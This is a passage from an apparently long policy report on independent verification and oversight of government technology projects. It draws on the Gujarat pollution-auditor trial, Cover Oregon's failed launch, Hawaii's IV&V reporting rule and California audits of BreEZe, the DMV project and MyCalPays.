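Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise backchecks at some factories under the old system, with no effect on the auditors' pay. The researchers could therefore compare what auditors reported with what someone else measured at the same factory soon afterward, under both systems.

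Under the old system, auditors reported that about 84% of readings were within the legal limit, while backchecks found 56%. For suspended particles, a form of air pollution, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the backchecks. Another 59% of the backchecks were over the limit. This suggests that the auditors chose numbers that would let a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean.

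The reform cut the excess of reported passes from about 29 in every 100 readings to about five, a fall of 81%. Some false reporting continued. For suspended particles, 39% of auditors' readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks.

The improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Some firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. The same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at factories in the reformed system than at its other factories.

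Factories under the reform then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged new measurements at factories in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The reduction was mainly in wastewater pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

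The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. Factories that discharged without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre on a test of how much oxygen the waste in water uses up as it decays. The limit was 30, so a factory at 191 could halve its pollution and still be far over the limit.

The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in honesty. A few very dirty factories under the old system raise the estimate, which drops to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. They argue that the extreme readings are genuine because those factories had also broken the rules before. They estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced a benefit of $7,300, but consider both figures far from definitive.

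The board's penalties may explain why only the worst polluters responded. When its own inspectors found a reading below 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when the reading was above ten times the limit. In the year before the trial, it disconnected utilities at about one factory in ten.

The auditors could not close a factory themselves. Their reports had an effect because the board could act on them, and the trial gives little reason to expect the same response where a regulator never uses its powers.

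### Four reforms tested as one package

The trial shows that the reforms worked as a package, but it can't show how much each one contributed, because every factory in the reformed group received all of them. The researchers judged their sample too small to test the reforms separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe. Random assignment would not help if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements. And if factories still chose their auditors, those known to be lenient would still win business, even with backchecks.

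The accuracy bonus began a year later than the other changes, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution under the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, while reports under the old system stayed roughly flat. The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, but the researchers did not randomise who received it, so anything else that changed for the reformed group at that moment could also explain the rise.

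The evidence for backchecks alone is more tentative. Auditors who had recently had a surprise backcheck became more accurate at factories under the old system. They may have realised that someone could check their work there too.

Higher income is also an unlikely explanation, because the same firm reported differently at different factories. Extra money from the reformed system would have given the firm more resources for all its audits.

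### Checking a software reviewer without a meter

The integrator usually doesn't choose or pay the IV&V reviewer, a protection that Gujarat's auditors lacked. But the reviewer's reports can also embarrass the sponsoring agency, which often does pay the reviewer. The Gujarat trial gives some support to Maryland's practice of having the state technology department manage the reviewer's contract, though Maryland's policy includes nothing like the trial's backchecks.

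A backcheck is much harder to arrange for software, because no instrument can measure how many faults remain in a licensing system or how likely the project is to finish late. In Gujarat, a college could measure emissions from the same boiler chimney ten days later and compare its reading with the auditor's.

Some software findings are nevertheless easy to repeat. If a reviewer reports that the system charges nurses the wrong renewal fee, another team can enter the same application and check the fee. An agency could have a second team repeat a random fifth of the reviewer's tests without telling the reviewer which ones. The sample would need to include tests that the reviewer said the software had passed, since an overly lenient reviewer would make mistakes there.

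An agency could also plant known faults in a copy of the software and see whether the reviewer reports them. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman with a similar idea, in which an employer randomly changes what an inspector is supposed to observe and checks whether the inspector reports the change. Planted faults could expose a reviewer who hadn't looked or who was hiding problems, but they would be a weaker test of skill because real faults may be subtler than planted ones.

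Judgements about schedules, staffing or users' needs are harder to check, because two competent reviewers may honestly disagree. If an agency paid two reviewers a bonus for agreeing, each might write what they expected the other to write. A reviewer who gave an unusual warning would risk losing the bonus, even if the warning was right.

A state also has far fewer technology projects than Gujarat has factories. Duflo and colleagues had more than 13,000 readings from auditors' reports, mostly from similar plants. A state with five large projects might wait years for each to succeed or fail, and would still have too few results to rank its reviewers fairly.

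Random assignment would also need some adjustment. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where learning a client's business is expensive, as in financial auditing. A software reviewer would probably have to stay for most of the project, and a state may have only a few qualified firms to choose from. The researchers think firms in such a small market may protect their reputations more carefully, but add that recent American experience shows this isn't enough without a regulator watching.

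The easiest parts of the reform for a state to copy would be having someone other than the sponsoring agency choose the reviewer and setting an adequate fee in advance, because neither requires measuring equipment. But the Gujarat trial tested these measures only in combination with backchecks.

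## What happens when the reviewer can only report?

A reviewer who can only report depends on someone else to act, so it matters who receives the reports. In Oregon, warnings about the state's health insurance website went mainly to the people running the project. Hawaii law requires IV&V reports to go to the legislature, and in the Netherlands a permanent public body gives advice that reaches parliament.

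### Two years of warnings about Cover Oregon

Oregon chose to build its own online health insurance marketplace under the federal Affordable Care Act and planned to open it on 1 October 2013. A public corporation, Cover Oregon, would run it. The Oregon Health Authority, a state agency, managed the technical work until Cover Oregon took it over in May 2013.

The fullest account is First Data's *Cover Oregon Website Implementation Assessment* (2014), which the governor's office commissioned after the website failed to open. First Data, a consultancy, interviewed 67 people and received more than 3,200 documents. Oracle, the software company whose consultants did much of the building, let First Data interview only one executive, who had joined the project only in November 2013. The criticism of Oracle therefore comes largely from its customer and the reviewers.

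The state's Health Authority dropped its plan to hire a systems integrator in 2011 and directed Oracle's consultants itself. It issued 43 purchase orders, worth about $132 million, for Oracle's work. Most of the consulting orders paid for hours worked, so the consultants could bill for their time even if they missed a deadline.

The reviewer was Maximus, a consulting firm hired for what Oregon called quality assurance. The work combined project oversight with some of the technical review that other states call IV&V. Dennis Richardson, who helped lead the legislature's budget committee, had held up $48 million of a federal grant until the Health Authority's director agreed to hire the firm, according to The Lund Report's *Nathanson Bill Requires Quality Assurance for IT Projects That Cover Oregon Ignored*. This got legislators a reviewer but did not oblige anyone to follow its advice.

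Maximus delivered its first risk assessment on 3 November 2011, almost two years before the launch date, and warned that without an integrator the state would carry more of the project's risk. All 13 people the firm interviewed thought the scope was poorly defined, according to KATU's *Audit reports chronicle Cover Oregon's failure* (2014), a local broadcaster's month-by-month summary of the reviews. The project had yet to hire three-quarters of its staff. The reviewers also pointed out that the delivery date was based on an outside deadline, not a technical estimate of how long the work would take.

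In March 2012 Maximus rated eight of 23 categories as high risk and 13 as medium. In May it gave several red (high-risk) ratings and found that the schedule lacked enough detail to plan state staffing. By August, according to First Data, every status category in one monthly report was red. The Lund Report counts 11 red categories out of 19 at about the same time. The two counts may come from different tables, because Maximus wrote separate reports for the Health Authority and Cover Oregon that used different lists of categories.

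KATU found that the reviewers had rated only four of 16 categories high-risk in October 2012, though one of the four was the schedule. In December they noted that paying Oracle by the hour gave it little reason to work quickly. In September 2013 they advised Cover Oregon not to pay Oracle's invoices until the state's Department of Justice had reviewed the contract.

That advice came very late. The reports were also slow to arrive. Maximus finalised its April 2013 report on 5 June and released its July report in September. If the September report took as long, Cover Oregon received the final version after the planned launch.

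### Who knew, and what they heard

First Data traced the reports through the state government and compared them with what project leaders told each group.

| Group | What it received from Maximus | What it heard or did |
|---|---|---|
| Managers at the Health Authority and Cover Oregon | Regular reports with ratings and suggested remedies | Replied to most findings, often without doing enough for Maximus to close them |
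| Cover Oregon's board | Some of the reports | Heard in June 2013 that not everything would work on 1 October |
| Legislative Fiscal Office, which analyses spending for legislators | Regular copies | Raised its own concerns from late 2012 |
| Legislative Oversight Committee | None | Heard every month that the project was on track |
| Governor's office | A letter from Richardson about the August 2012 report | Heard that the managers had dealt with the problems |
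| Federal health insurance officials | Project status reports that sometimes left out Maximus's ratings | Allowed the launch to go ahead after a review on 11 and 12 September 2013 |

Several members of the oversight committee told First Data they had not known Maximus was reviewing the project. The Legislative Fiscal Office, which worked for the same legislature, had Maximus's reports, and First Data could not establish why the committee did not have them. Rocky King, Cover Oregon's executive director, briefed the committee each month. He said he was nervous about the deadline but believed the project would meet it because Oracle had told him it would.

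King first warned the governor's office on 31 July 2013 that the website might need to open in stages, but he still described the project as on track. On 16 September he ended a presentation to legislators with the line "Bottom Line: We are on track to launch." On 30 September, the day before the launch, Cover Oregon told the governor's office that the website would not open.

Some people in the legislature did press for answers. In an email exchange, Bob Cummings, the Legislative Fiscal Office's technology analyst, told Carolyn Lawson, the Health Authority's chief information officer, to expect another appearance before a joint committee, where she would have to report in detail on progress in addressing Maximus's concerns. But Cummings was overseeing several other projects at the same time, and First Data judged that this limited the oversight.

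The Lund Report repeats a claim by the *Oregonian* newspaper that Lawson tried in January 2013 to make Maximus write a more favourable review, and that officials in another department stopped her. According to the Associated Press (2014), Lawson told the newspaper that she had repeatedly warned Bruce Goldberg, the Health Authority's director, and that he took no action. Goldberg declined to comment on her claim. Both accounts could be true, since an official may give her superior bad news in private and still not want it in an outsider's report.

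### What the managers did about the findings

Maximus's advice led to some activity. In August 2012 Maximus recommended that the project's executive committee keep an agenda and minutes. A manager responded by forming a work group, but First Data found no record of what the group did. The following month, when the project's risk log listed poor relations between the agencies, the three directors each chose a person for a new leadership team. In October Maximus found that the project's governance still didn't appear to be working. The executive committee stopped its formal meetings in January 2013, and First Data found no document explaining why.

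The managers kept a log of risks and had marked 139 of them as closed by 23 September 2013, but only 36% of these had a closing date. First Data also found that the managers had closed some risks without any real remedy. A legislator who saw only the number of closed risks could have thought the project was becoming safer.

Some advice was easier to follow. In January 2013 Maximus recommended hiring a national firm to deal with security problems, and Cover Oregon did so eight months later, according to KATU. Managers could do this by signing a contract, but acting on most of the governance findings required the Health Authority, Cover Oregon and the state's Department of Human Services to agree on who was in charge. First Data concluded that no one person or body had authority over the whole project.

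Better information about progress existed, but few people saw it. Oracle regularly charted the hours of development work completed and the total it expected to need. On 1 May 2013 the chart showed about 5,700 hours completed out of 7,400. By 21 August the developers had completed about 7,900 hours, more than the total estimated in May, but the estimate had grown to nearly 9,000.

The team had done about 2,200 hours of work in 16 weeks but reduced the remaining work by only about 640 hours. At that rate, 40 hours a week, the last 1,070 hours or so would have taken 27 more weeks, until late February 2014. The launch was less than six weeks away. Progress might have sped up as the developers ran out of new problems, but this calculation makes the danger much clearer than another red rating. Cover Oregon's project team told First Data that its view of these charts was "almost zero".

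The reviewers knew their reports were becoming repetitive. In a June 2012 email exchange (Cummings and Lemelin, 2012), a Maximus consultant told the legislature's analyst that he was struggling to make his report more than another "long list of red risks". He was also frustrated that he could see plenty of activity on the project but had no way to measure progress.

### The cost of the failed launch

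The public could not enrol through the website on 1 October. Oregon used paper applications instead, which staff entered into the parts of the system that worked. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Oracle Was Primary Cause of Oregon's Failed Health Insurance Exchange Website* (2016) reports that the state hired and trained 382 temporary staff. Enrolling people this way had cost about $7 million extra by the end of March 2014.

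On 25 April 2014, Cover Oregon's board voted unanimously to abandon its own technology and use the federal website. *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2017), from the US Government Accountability Office, puts the cost of such moves at about $84.3 million for Oregon and Hawaii together. Only part of that sum was Oregon's, and not all of Oregon's part resulted from ignoring Maximus. If the state had listened in 2012, it would still have had to spend money on a smaller system or on joining the federal one.

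Estimates of the total waste vary by source. Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee put it at $305 million in the title of their report, and blamed mismanagement and political interference. The committee's Democrats blamed Oracle. Oracle claimed it had delivered a working website by the end of February 2014, but Goldberg, who was by then running Cover Oregon, testified that people could enroll only about half the time. Oracle told First Data that the state had never settled its requirements and had been late with its test cases. Maximus had criticised both sides, so its reports support part of each account.

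The state could have reduced the harm without stopping the project. KATU reported that in September 2012 Maximus suggested narrowing the scope and preparing in case the website was not ready. Cover Oregon wrote a contingency plan, but during 2013 its planners concentrated on breakdowns lasting a day or two. A full plan for enrolling people on paper would have been useful even if the warnings had proved exaggerated.

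In early 2014 Oregon's legislators considered House Bill 4122, which required outside quality assurance on all state technology projects worth more than $5 million and some smaller ones. Reports would go to agency directors, the boards of public corporations and the state's chief information officer, but not automatically to the legislature, according to The Lund Report. First Data adds that the recipients would have to act on any problems reported. The reviewer could therefore trigger action, though this power would be weak if forming another work group counted as action.

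### Reports that Hawaii's legislators receive

Under Hawaii's ten-day rule (section 27-43.6 of the state's statutes), an executive in King's position could not withhold IV&V reports from an oversight committee for long. Journalists and competing contractors can also read the reports online.

The ten days begin only when the chief information officer receives the report, which the reviewers must first write and check with the project. Legislators received the January 2022 review of the state's new unemployment insurance system with a letter dated 7 March, five weeks after the month ended. The February 2025 review of the state's child support system went out on 27 March. Legislators can follow a project through these reports, but the problems they read about will usually be at least a month old.

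In November 2025, when the business registration project was on hold, its reviewers listed 11 open findings and 29 recommendations for dealing with them. The project team had begun work on 20 of the recommendations and had not started the other nine, according to the review that the Hawaii Office of Enterprise Technology Services passed on. Public Consulting Group's *Business Registration Modernization (BRM) Project* (2025), the December review, lists the same findings and recommendations. No recommendation had changed status, and the reviewers wrote that much of the report "remains unchanged from the previous month".

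This is at most weak evidence that publication fails, because the project was still on hold in December. Also, the letters sending the two reports to the legislature are both dated 10 December 2025. If that date is right, legislators had no chance to react to the November findings before the reviewers wrote the next report.

The nine untouched recommendations show a limit of the rule, however. Three concerned the schedule, including breaking it into smaller tasks and getting both sides to agree on it. The team could probably have done some of that during the pause, but nobody has to explain to legislators why it didn't.

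### Findings that close without a repair

Hawaii's unemployment insurance project was in worse condition in January 2022. Public Consulting Group's *Hawaii Unemployment Insurance Modernization (HUI Mod) Project* (2022) concluded that the project would miss its October 2022 launch date and that efforts to recover had not worked. Testing of the benefits software was seven sprints behind (a sprint is a short, fixed period of development work), so the reviewers could not judge the quality of the code. The development contractor did not expect to have a new timetable until April.

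The project did respond to some of the findings. The contractor added developers for the tax software and for moving old data. The team produced a better test plan, though the reviewers still found gaps in it. The contractor's action plan did not explain how it would make up the lost time.

The reviewers closed one risk that month, about work missing from the schedule, and opened three new ones. The team had not added the missing work. The reviewers closed that risk because they would track the problem under another entry, about delays in deciding what the tax and employer software should do. This was reasonable bookkeeping, but anyone counting closed findings would have recorded an improvement.

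A child support project in Hawaii is a more encouraging example. The state's Child Support Enforcement Agency was moving its system, KEIKI, off an old mainframe. The team had trouble extracting reliable data from the old system, which delayed its tests of batch jobs, the programs that process many records together. Accuity, the accounting and consulting firm that reviewed the project, had made a recommendation about the data problem, apparently in December 2024.

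Accuity's *KEIKI Replatform Off Mainframe (KROM) Project* (2025), the review for February 2025, closes that recommendation because the agency had acted, though nobody had threatened to withhold a payment or stop the work. Its staff were improving how they extracted data, introducing automatic checks and holding frequent working sessions with the other agencies involved. The share of batch jobs the team had validated rose from 16% in January to 38% in February.

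The repair was only partial. In the same review, Accuity still reported failures in copying data between systems and advised the agency to introduce automatic checks. Accuity had closed the recommendation because of what staff were doing, although the underlying problem remained. Eight other observations were still open, and the team found 24 new defects that month while resolving nine. The agency might also have improved its data work without being told to, since the delays were obvious to its own testers.

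Even so, the example suggests that a report alone may be enough when fixing a problem is easier than explaining every month why it remains. That was probably true here, because the agency wanted reliable data and could improve the process largely with its own staff, without admitting that the whole project was in trouble. Oregon's managers faced much harder choices, such as giving up features that another agency wanted or telling the governor that the website would be late.

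A reviewer that was not a hired firm would face the same difficulty. In the Netherlands, a permanent public body called the Bureau ICT-toetsing, now the Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, examines large government technology projects. It can only advise, but its opinions reach parliament, where members can ask a minister to justify ignoring them. A permanent body has less reason than a private firm to worry about its next contract. In 2017 the Dutch government stopped a long-running project to modernise the national population register. The minister made that decision, and one cancelled project is little evidence of how often ministers follow such advice.

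### Why accurate warnings fail

Psychologists and management researchers use three terms for ways people mishandle bad news about a project. Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a failing course of action, often because of money already spent or promises already made. The mum effect is the tendency to withhold or soften bad news before it reaches the person who needs it. The deaf effect occurs when that person receives the news but ignores or overrules it.

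All three fit parts of the Oregon case. The developers worked in rounds, and the last was due to finish in April 2013. When it became clear they would not be ready, the team added three more rounds, the last due to finish in August. First Data found that these additions kept the team hopeful and made people slower to recognise how serious the problems were. As a result, user testing slipped from April to June, and it was incomplete at the launch date.

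This looks like escalation of commitment, but the managers also had ordinary reasons to continue. Federal law set the date for the marketplace, and nearly finished software can be worth completing even after a large overspend. The decision should depend on the cost of finishing, not on the money already spent. Suppose a state has spent $100 million on a system, and finishing it would cost $20 million while a replacement would cost $50 million. Finishing is the better choice if it is likely to work. If the chance of success is only one in three, trying to finish would cost about $53 million on average, because the state would spend the $20 million and then probably need the replacement as well. A reviewer's estimate of that chance could change the decision, but managers can't use a red rating in this calculation.

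Cover Oregon showed the mum effect in what it told outsiders. In February 2013, its internal report rated scope, schedule and quality red, but most of the ratings it gave federal officials that month were yellow or green. A Cover Oregon quality report from July noted that staff had discussed a slow launch only internally and had not used the words "unstable" and "unreliable".

King also had a personal reason to sound confident. Under the board's policy, he complied with his instructions only if the project was on track to open on 1 October, so he would have had to report his own failure to warn the board accurately. The board relied mainly on information from him and his staff, and voted that he was in compliance every time until September 2013. It finally refused to approve his compliance on 17 October, after the website had missed its opening date.

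Hawaii's rule deals with this problem fairly well, because the reviewer's words reach legislators without passing through the project's director. It does less about the deaf effect. Oregon's managers had the full reports, and many accepted that the schedule was bad, but they carried on anyway. In February 2013 Cover Oregon replied to Maximus that people had long seen the date as "overly aggressive and unreasonable", according to KATU.

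First Data's interviews suggest that leaders had become "de-sensitized" to red ratings, which they considered normal for such a large project on such a short timetable. They had a point, because a manager learns little from a red rating if most large projects get one. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 projects, of which five will fail. The reviewer rates all five red, along with 12 of the 15 that will succeed. A project rated red then has a 5 in 17 chance of failing, or 29%, which is hardly higher than the 25% for all 20 projects. The rating is therefore nearly useless for deciding which project to stop, even though the reviewer flagged every project that will fail.

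Leaders also heard more comforting reports from Oracle's staff, who regularly told them that the next release would work, despite a record of missed dates. King told First Data that he had trusted Oracle's leaders and had "let the dream affect my judgment". Richardson recalled the governor saying that they needed to trust the team, though Richardson was by then running against the governor and had reason to tell the story that way.

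Cover Oregon did better with the project's connection to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Its managers agreed in advance on formal trigger points for switching to a fallback, and eventually arranged for staff to enrol people by hand. No outsider had the power to impose this, but the agreed triggers left the managers less room to argue that one more release would solve the problem.

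## What happened where an overseer could shut projects down?

In California, the Department of Technology receives the reviewers' reports and can stop a project. If Oregon's only problem was that its reviewers lacked power, California's failing projects should have ended much sooner.

Two state audits published in early 2015 suggest that the department was slow to use its power to halt projects. They covered five projects, and the department had known about serious problems in three of them for more than a year. It let the BreEZe licensing system continue, terminated most of a motor vehicle project 29 months after the first serious warning, and suspended a payroll project only in the month that the sponsoring agency dismissed the integrator.

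### Nearly 180 concerns about BreEZe

In California, the sponsoring agency usually hires its own IV&V contractor. For BreEZe, the technology department hired the contractor itself and assigned an analyst to oversee how the Department of Consumer Affairs ran the project. According to the California State Auditor's *California Department of Consumer Affairs’ BreEZe System* (2015), the contractor and the analyst raised nearly 180 significant concerns between December 2010 and September 2014, or about four a month.

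One of the most important warnings came early, in February 2011, when the IV&V contractor reported that Consumer Affairs was not maintaining a baseline, an agreed and current list of what the system had to do. The agency had taken its requirements from earlier projects it had abandoned, and wrongly assumed that its boards all handled fees and applications in much the same way. The project director said the lack of a baseline was intentional, because the integrator, Accenture, planned to work out the design with the boards in repeated rounds. The auditor's technical expert thought this method could work, but only if someone kept the list up to date. He believed the state should have suspended the project and fixed the list when the reviewers raised the problem.

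A pause in February 2011 would have cost the state little, because it didn't sign its contracts with Accenture until that September and had no integrator's team to pay while work stopped.

When user testing began in November 2012, the system had almost 1,700 unresolved defects. In January 2013, it failed to give the expected result on the first attempt in 61% of tests. The agency had planned eight weeks of testing for the first ten boards, but the testing took 11 months because the testers were also redesigning the system.

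Those ten boards began using BreEZe in October 2013, and eight of their executive officers later told the auditor that it had made their work less efficient. Not all of their complaints are well supported. The nursing board reported long delays but kept few records to prove them, and the applications the auditor sampled took well under the legal maximum time on average.

BreEZe's estimated cost rose from $28 million in 2009 to $96 million in January 2015, while the number of boards and similar bodies in the plan fell from 37 to 18. The estimated cost per body therefore rose about sevenfold. This comparison makes the project look slightly worse than it was, because the 18 bodies served about two-thirds of the licence holders.

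In October 2014 the technology department's director gave the California State Auditor three reasons for not halting BreEZe: the project was moving in the right direction, its problems could be fixed, and the system worked. The last reason had some merit by then, since ten boards depended on the system, but it could not have justified inaction in 2011 or 2012. Events contradicted the first reason three months later, when Consumer Affairs reported that it could no longer afford its contracts with Accenture and proposed a smaller project.

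The contracts also made stopping less attractive. Accenture had asked for 44 changes to the state's standard terms before bidding. The Department of General Services, which then handled such purchases, accepted 18, rewrote 19 and rejected seven, and the state agreed to more changes in later negotiations. The final terms limited Consumer Affairs' ability to terminate the contracts and weakened its right to keep what Accenture had built if it ended them early, so a replacement integrator might have had to start with less. Accenture was the only bidder the state considered responsive, which probably made its requests harder to refuse.

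Money already spent was a smaller obstacle to halting BreEZe than readers might assume from the $96 million estimate. By the end of September 2014, the state had spent about $11.4 million under its BreEZe contracts, including $5.7 million of the $34.3 million design contract. These figures exclude the cost of the state's own staff, but a halt could still have avoided much of the planned spending.

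The technology department eventually changed course. In June 2014 the project team informally estimated that finishing the whole system would cost $300 million. By December, the department had renegotiated the design contract to remove the last 19 bodies. That one estimate seems to have had more effect than nearly four years of concerns raised every month, perhaps because, as the California State Auditor says, officials never fully compared the costs of continuing and stopping.

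### Saving half of the motor vehicle project

The Department of Motor Vehicles wanted to modernise its driver licence and vehicle registration systems. In January 2009 it cut its estimate from $242 million to $208 million because the integrator, Electronic Data Systems, had bid very low. Hewlett-Packard later bought the integrator and took over the work.

An oversight consultant hired by the motor vehicle department first reported inadequate staffing in August 2010, after key members of the integrator's team had left. In February 2011, the consultant reported that the project had used more than half its development time and still had no complete schedule. Without one, project staff could not estimate whether they had enough money to finish. In its second audit of 2015, the California State Auditor noted that the consultant was also reporting inadequate quality checks and slow handling of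 risks. The auditor's expert thought a project could survive any one of these problems, but that together they threatened the whole system.

The technology department received the consultant's reports and did little about them. Its executives met the integrator and recommended a staffing plan. Its own analyst did not regularly attend project meetings and became active only about a year before the project ended, according to an independent assessment that the department received in 2014.

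In May 2012 the motor vehicle department sent the integrator a cure notice. The technology department waited until October to set a timetable for resolving the problems. After seeing little progress, it ended the work on vehicle registration in January 2013 and told the motor vehicle department to finish only the nearly complete part of the driver licence system. The state had spent about $138 million by March, when that part went into use.

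The state's chief information officer defended the department's delay in shutting the project down. He said that if the department had acted sooner, the state would have upgraded neither system and would have wasted the money it had invested. The California State Auditor accepted that the delay had allowed the state to finish the driver licence work.

This is a good argument against terminating the whole project in 2011, but the department had other choices. It could have demanded a complete schedule that year, or refused to let the registration work continue without one. Its January 2013 order stopped one half of the project and kept the other, and it might have given that order eight months earlier, after the cure notice. Nobody knows whether acting earlier would have rescued the registration system. But the inadequate staffing and missing schedule that the consultant had reported by early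 2011 both contributed to the termination.

### A payroll pilot that the reviewers approved

MyCalPays was the State Controller's attempt to replace the state's payroll and personnel systems. Its estimated cost rose from $132 million when the state approved it in 2004 to $373 million by March 2012, when the project was on its second integrator, SAP. The technology department's own analysts oversaw the project and reported problems well before the first pilot.

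| Date | What the analysts reported | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid 2011 | Delays in converting old data | The controller sent SAP a cure notice in August, and SAP hired a subcontractor |
| September 2011 | No routine quality reviews of SAP's testing work, and test results that the IV&V contractor could not verify | Testing problems appeared again in the April and May 2012 reports |
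| January 2012 | The controller's staff might not learn to maintain the system | The controller logged the risk, but staff were not attending SAP's training in April |
| May 2012 | An unfinished plan for a failed payroll run, less than two weeks before the pilot | The pilot went ahead in June |

The pilot covered 1,300 of the controller's own employees. The system overpaid some and underpaid others, and it also made mistakes in their deductions and leave balances. In August the controller postponed the second pilot because the errors kept recurring.

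According to the controller's project director, everyone important had agreed that the first pilot should go ahead, including the oversight analyst and the IV&V contractor. If so, the reviewers had undercut their own reports, because an official who read the warnings and then heard about a unanimous vote could reasonably have thought the reviewers considered the risks acceptable.

In October 2012 the controller sent SAP another cure notice, listing 13 complaints. SAP did not accept responsibility, and in February 2013 the controller terminated its contract, leaving the project without an integrator. The technology department suspended the project later that month, after the state had spent $262 million.

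The California State Auditor found no evidence that the department had acted on the analysts' warnings before the suspension. The chief information officer said a main consideration had been the "litigation posture" of the controller and SAP. He thought that acting before the controller had used the contract's dispute process could have weakened the state's legal position.

That was a sensible concern about suspending the project or giving orders to SAP, but a poor reason for leaving the controller alone. The department could have told the controller to finish the plan for a failed payroll run or delay the pilot until it was ready. Even so, the auditor's expert cautioned that earlier intervention might not have made much difference to the project's success.

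### Two projects that did not need a halt

The auditor's expert also reviewed at least a year of monthly oversight reports on two other projects and concluded that the technology department was right not to intervene in either.

The Employment Development Department was updating the state's unemployment insurance services. Oversight reports on the project listed only risks that the expert considered normal for such a complex project. But when the department released part of the new claims system in September 2013, staff had to remove old "stop payment" markers by hand before the system would authorise new payments. Within two weeks, about 30% of claimants had their benefits held for manual review.

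The agency had known that staff would need to remove the markers but had expected far fewer cases. The reviewers had not predicted the scale of the problem either. The agency met twice a day to deal with the faults, and the technology department checked that the agency's approach was adequate. In October the agency reported that it had cleared the backlog. A power to halt the project would not have prevented this failure, because nobody had given a warning that would have justified using it. Stopping the repair work afterwards could have left claimants waiting longer.

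At the Franchise Tax Board, which was building a $538 million tax system, internal reviewers had reported too few staff, a habit of postponing features and a growing number of defects. These sound like the early warnings on the failed projects. But the board had moved more people onto the project and had a process to keep it from postponing critical features, and most of the open defects were minor. The technology department's analyst therefore saw no major risk, and the auditor's expert agreed.

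These examples suggest that an official deciding whether to halt a project should consider how the agency responds to findings as well as how many there are. The evidence is limited, because the expert already knew that the motor vehicle and payroll projects had failed when he judged that the department should have intervened, and warnings look clearer in hindsight. The two healthier projects were also unfinished, and he said that the department might still need to intervene.

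### Why the department hesitated

The department had no written criteria for suspending or terminating a project. As a problem moved up to the chief information officer, someone at each step had to judge whether the agency was dealing with it adequately. Some judgement is unavoidable, but unless a rule requires action when, for example, a project has gone six months without a schedule, an official can always put off the decision until the next report.

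The department had a procedure for passing problems up to management, with a one-page form for describing the problem and recommending a remedy, but nobody was using it. The deputy director in charge of oversight, who had taken the job in April 2014, did not know the procedure existed until the auditors showed it to her.

She described suspension and termination as a last resort. The auditor's expert argued that the threat of suspension could persuade an agency to fix problems, provided the department used it carefully and under clear rules. If the department waits until everything else has failed, the threat loses most of its value because the project may already be beyond repair.

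In its reply to the audit, the department said it did have criteria. The California State Auditor answered that the department had not shared them during the audit and that they covered only cases where the need to intervene was already obvious.

The analysts also had conflicting jobs, because they were supposed to advise agencies on running a project well while reporting the agencies' failures and pressing for corrections. The chief information officer considered them independent because a different division gave agencies direct help. But an analyst who has spent a year coaching a team may feel partly responsible for its success, and recommending that the project be stopped could then mean admitting that the coaching had failed.

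Some agencies, meanwhile, seem to have regarded oversight as a service they had bought, and had complained that they were not getting their full allocation of the analysts' time. A customer can decline a consultant's advice, and the deputy director acknowledged that agencies were unclear about the department's authority and did not always accept its guidance. The department's introductory presentation did little to clear up the confusion, because it left out the agencies' duty to respond promptly to findings and the penalties they could face if they did not.

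Staff turnover made matters worse. In 2012, 17 oversight staff left a division that averaged 21 filled positions. MyCalPays lost three analysts between May 2012 and February 2013, during and after the failed pilot. In July 2012 its newest analyst wrote that he would not address several of his predecessors' conclusions until he could check the basis for them. He was poorly placed to recommend stopping a project on which the state had already spent more than $200 million.

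A new analyst could not learn much from the files either. Each month's briefing for the chief information officer overwrote the previous one, and nobody took minutes when he met the agencies' leaders. The deputy director said minutes would discourage frank discussion. They might have, but without them the department could not easily show that an agency had promised the same fix several times. On BreEZe, the steady flow of concerns may also have produced the deaf effect seen in Oregon.

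### When more money needs approval

California can also delay a project's additional funding without ordering a halt. An agency must file a special project report if a project's cost, benefits or schedule differ from the approved plan by 10% or more, or if its requirements change substantially. The agency cannot request more money until the technology department approves the report, and the department may attach conditions.

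This power should be easier to use than suspension, because the agency has to ask for approval and explain itself, and the department can withhold approval until it is satisfied with the explanation. BreEZe had to seek approval repeatedly, each time with a cost increase far above 10%.

| BreEZe plan | Estimated cost | Change from previous plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, November 2009 | $27.5 million | | Approved |
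| First special report, 2011 | $45.8 million | Up 67% | Approved |
| Second, 2013 | $77.9 million | Up 70% | Approved in October 2013 |
| Third, June 2014 | $118.4 million, for only the first 18 bodies | Up 52% | Approved in July, withdrawn in September |

When the technology department approved the second report, it required Consumer Affairs to provide a schedule for the next group of boards. It then approved the third report even though Consumer Affairs had not provided one. On MyCalPays, the department could not show that it had tracked the conditions attached to the fourth report or checked them before approving the fifth. The controller may have met those conditions, but the department had no evidence either way.

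The timing was also poor. The department approved those two MyCalPays reports in December 2009 and March 2012. The analysts' first warnings about data and testing came between those dates, when the controller did not need the department's approval for anything.

The department had no guidance on which conditions to set or when an agency had to meet them. Conditions that an agency must meet before approval probably work better than promises to meet them later. The deputy director described a health and human services project that had to produce a report on its costs before the department would approve its request. This gave the agency a reason to do the work at once, and nobody had to check on it a year later.

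After the BreEZe audit, the California State Auditor recommended setting limits on cost increases and delays. An agency that exceeded them would have to compare the costs and benefits of continuing, and the department would use the result to decide whether to approve more spending or stop the project. The auditor's *Report 2014-116 Recommendation 14 Responses* records five years of replies. The department introduced calculations of how far a project had departed from its plan and a process that required its staff to pass on cost and schedule concerns that an agency had not addressed.

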